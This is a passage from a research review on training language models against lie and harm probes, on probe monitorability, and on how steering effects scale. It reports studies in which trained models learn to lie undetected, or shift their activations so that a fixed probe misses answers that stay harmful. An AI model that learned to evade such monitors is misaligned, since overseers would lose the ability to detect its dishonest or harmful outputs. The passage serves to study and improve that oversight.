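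Cundy and Gleave found that two other training choices favored honesty. The first was strong KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. The penalty mattered much less with a probe that caught about 90% of lies. The second was direct preference optimization, which trains the model on a fixed set of paired replies rather than on replies it generates during training. It kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had little opportunity to discover which lies the probe missed.

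A better detector also leaves fewer successful lies to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave used a more capable reward model, the detection rate needed for honesty rose from about 60% to 75%. Larger models may likewise need fewer examples to learn to evade a probe, so the 95% result may not carry over to them.

The signal remained even in the evasive model's lies. Most of them scored below the probe's threshold, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold could have caught those lies but would also have produced more false positives. Because the probe read the original model's activations, this result describes the wording of the lies, not how the trained model represents them.

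In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also applied their probes to a frozen copy of the model, and they found no sign that the trained model evaded them. They trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct claims that one probe had flagged as likely hallucinations, and used other probes to score the corrections. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of that reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and the trained model alone accounted for 10 points. The trained model made about as many factual claims per reply as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The scoring probes selected successful corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original model's, though Prasad and colleagues caution that more training might change this.

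*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests the riskier arrangement, in which the probe is applied to the model being trained. The 2026 paper started with two models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to produce activations that a probe would class as harmless. With a fixed probe, the activations crossed the threshold and the training penalty fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness, so the information was still in the activations and the old probe was misclassifying it.

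Updating the probe after each training step worked much better. Harmfulness fell substantially, although the models rarely refused outright and tended instead to reinterpret a dangerous request as an innocent one or produce broken text. A separate experiment tested whether a Qwen model stayed honest under pressure to contradict its beliefs. Training against a single linear probe raised its honesty rate from 47% to 63%, and using several linear probes at once raised it to 75%. With only 100 test prompts, the difference between 63% and 75% could be due to chance.

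New linear probes worked nearly as well on the trained models as on the originals, with AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty. But these scores come from a fixed collection of labeled replies, not from replies that the trained models wrote. They show that the models still represent whether a given text is harmful or dishonest. A monitor has to catch the failures a model still produces, and after this kind of training those may be the ones least like the labeled examples.

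The same paper reviews earlier work, including that of Taufeeque and colleagues, and concludes that whether a model becomes honest or learns to evade the detector depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and the regularization, which fits what Cundy and Gleave found. Studies that set out to defeat monitors have succeeded against some kinds of probe and not others, so a probe that works well under ordinary training may still fail against a deliberate attack.

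### Larger models

Lies seem to become easier to detect as models grow. Cundy and Gleave's probe had an AUROC of 0.981 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.989 at 3 billion, 0.993 at 8 billion and 0.995 at 70 billion. The evidence on steering is less consistent.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three models toward and away from refusal. They fitted this curve to the largest effect in each model, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

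effect = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

It gives 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion and 0.08 for the 70-billion. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit three falling points almost perfectly, so such a curve is little use for predicting what happens in larger models.

Steering away from refusal had more effect than steering toward it at every model size. Ali and colleagues suspect that chat training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to steer away from it. If so, a direction may look more powerful because it leads away from the model's default behavior, which could also explain a difference in causal control between a failure and the correct behavior.

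Larger models may also recover from steering while they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward something irrelevant. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began an explanation of probability by discussing standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and returned to the question. It restarted and improved its answer in only 3.8% of trials, but four smaller models did so in less than 1%. McKenzie and colleagues can't separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and training, and they counted only recoveries that the model put into words.

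An informal test in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* offers similar evidence. The author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. This worked on the smaller models, but the larger ones became incoherent before they made the error. The author thinks a specific false fact may be unusually hard to steer toward, and a commenter reports that a different steering method worked on Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters without a clear limit.

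*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia family of models. It classed 5 of 23 concepts as steerable in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the average effect of steering more than tripled between the two. Both figures leveled off after 2.8 billion parameters. Steering may therefore become easier while small models are still acquiring clear concepts, then harder at larger sizes, but these studies differ too much in their targets and methods to establish that. None of them includes a model close to the current frontier.

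### A surviving probe is not a surviving asymmetry

A failure probe can keep working after training even if failures are no longer easier to read than correct behavior. To test whether the asymmetry survives, a study would have to compare both failures and correct behavior with the reference class, before and after training. No known study has done this. Duszenko compared four finished models but did not follow any of them through training.

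In the ten-axis example, the failure probe's performance and the asymmetry can change independently. Before training, failures have an AUROC of 0.98 against neutral text and correct replies have 0.75. Suppose training teaches the model to shift every correct reply along one shared axis, by the same amount as before. Correct replies then also reach 0.98, so the asymmetry disappears even though the failure probe works as well as it did. If the AUROC instead fell to 0.90 for failures and 0.60 for correct replies, the probe would be worse but the gap would grow from 0.23 to 0.30.

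Successful training makes the comparison harder by leaving fewer failures to study. If sycophancy falls from 20% of replies to 2%, a sample of 5,000 replies contains 1,000 failures before training and 100 afterwards. The gap could shrink just because the sample of failures is smaller, so the researcher should use 100 examples of each class at both stages.

Aliasing is also a problem here, because a correct reply in Duszenko's conversations always disagrees with the user. A model that has learned to resist users might start to disagree with users who are right, and a probe for correct replies could then classify these new mistakes as correct.

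Researchers could run a first test with little work, using existing models. The distilled Llama model that had the largest gap in Duszenko's study is also one of the successors that Tsatsos compared with their base models. Researchers could run Duszenko's labeled sentences through both the distilled model and its base model. In each model, they could train one probe to distinguish sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences and another to distinguish correct anchors from neutral sentences, then compare the two models' gaps. Because the base model didn't write the sentences, the test would show only how distillation changed the way the model represents them. Testing the model's own behavior would require new conversations at each stage of training.
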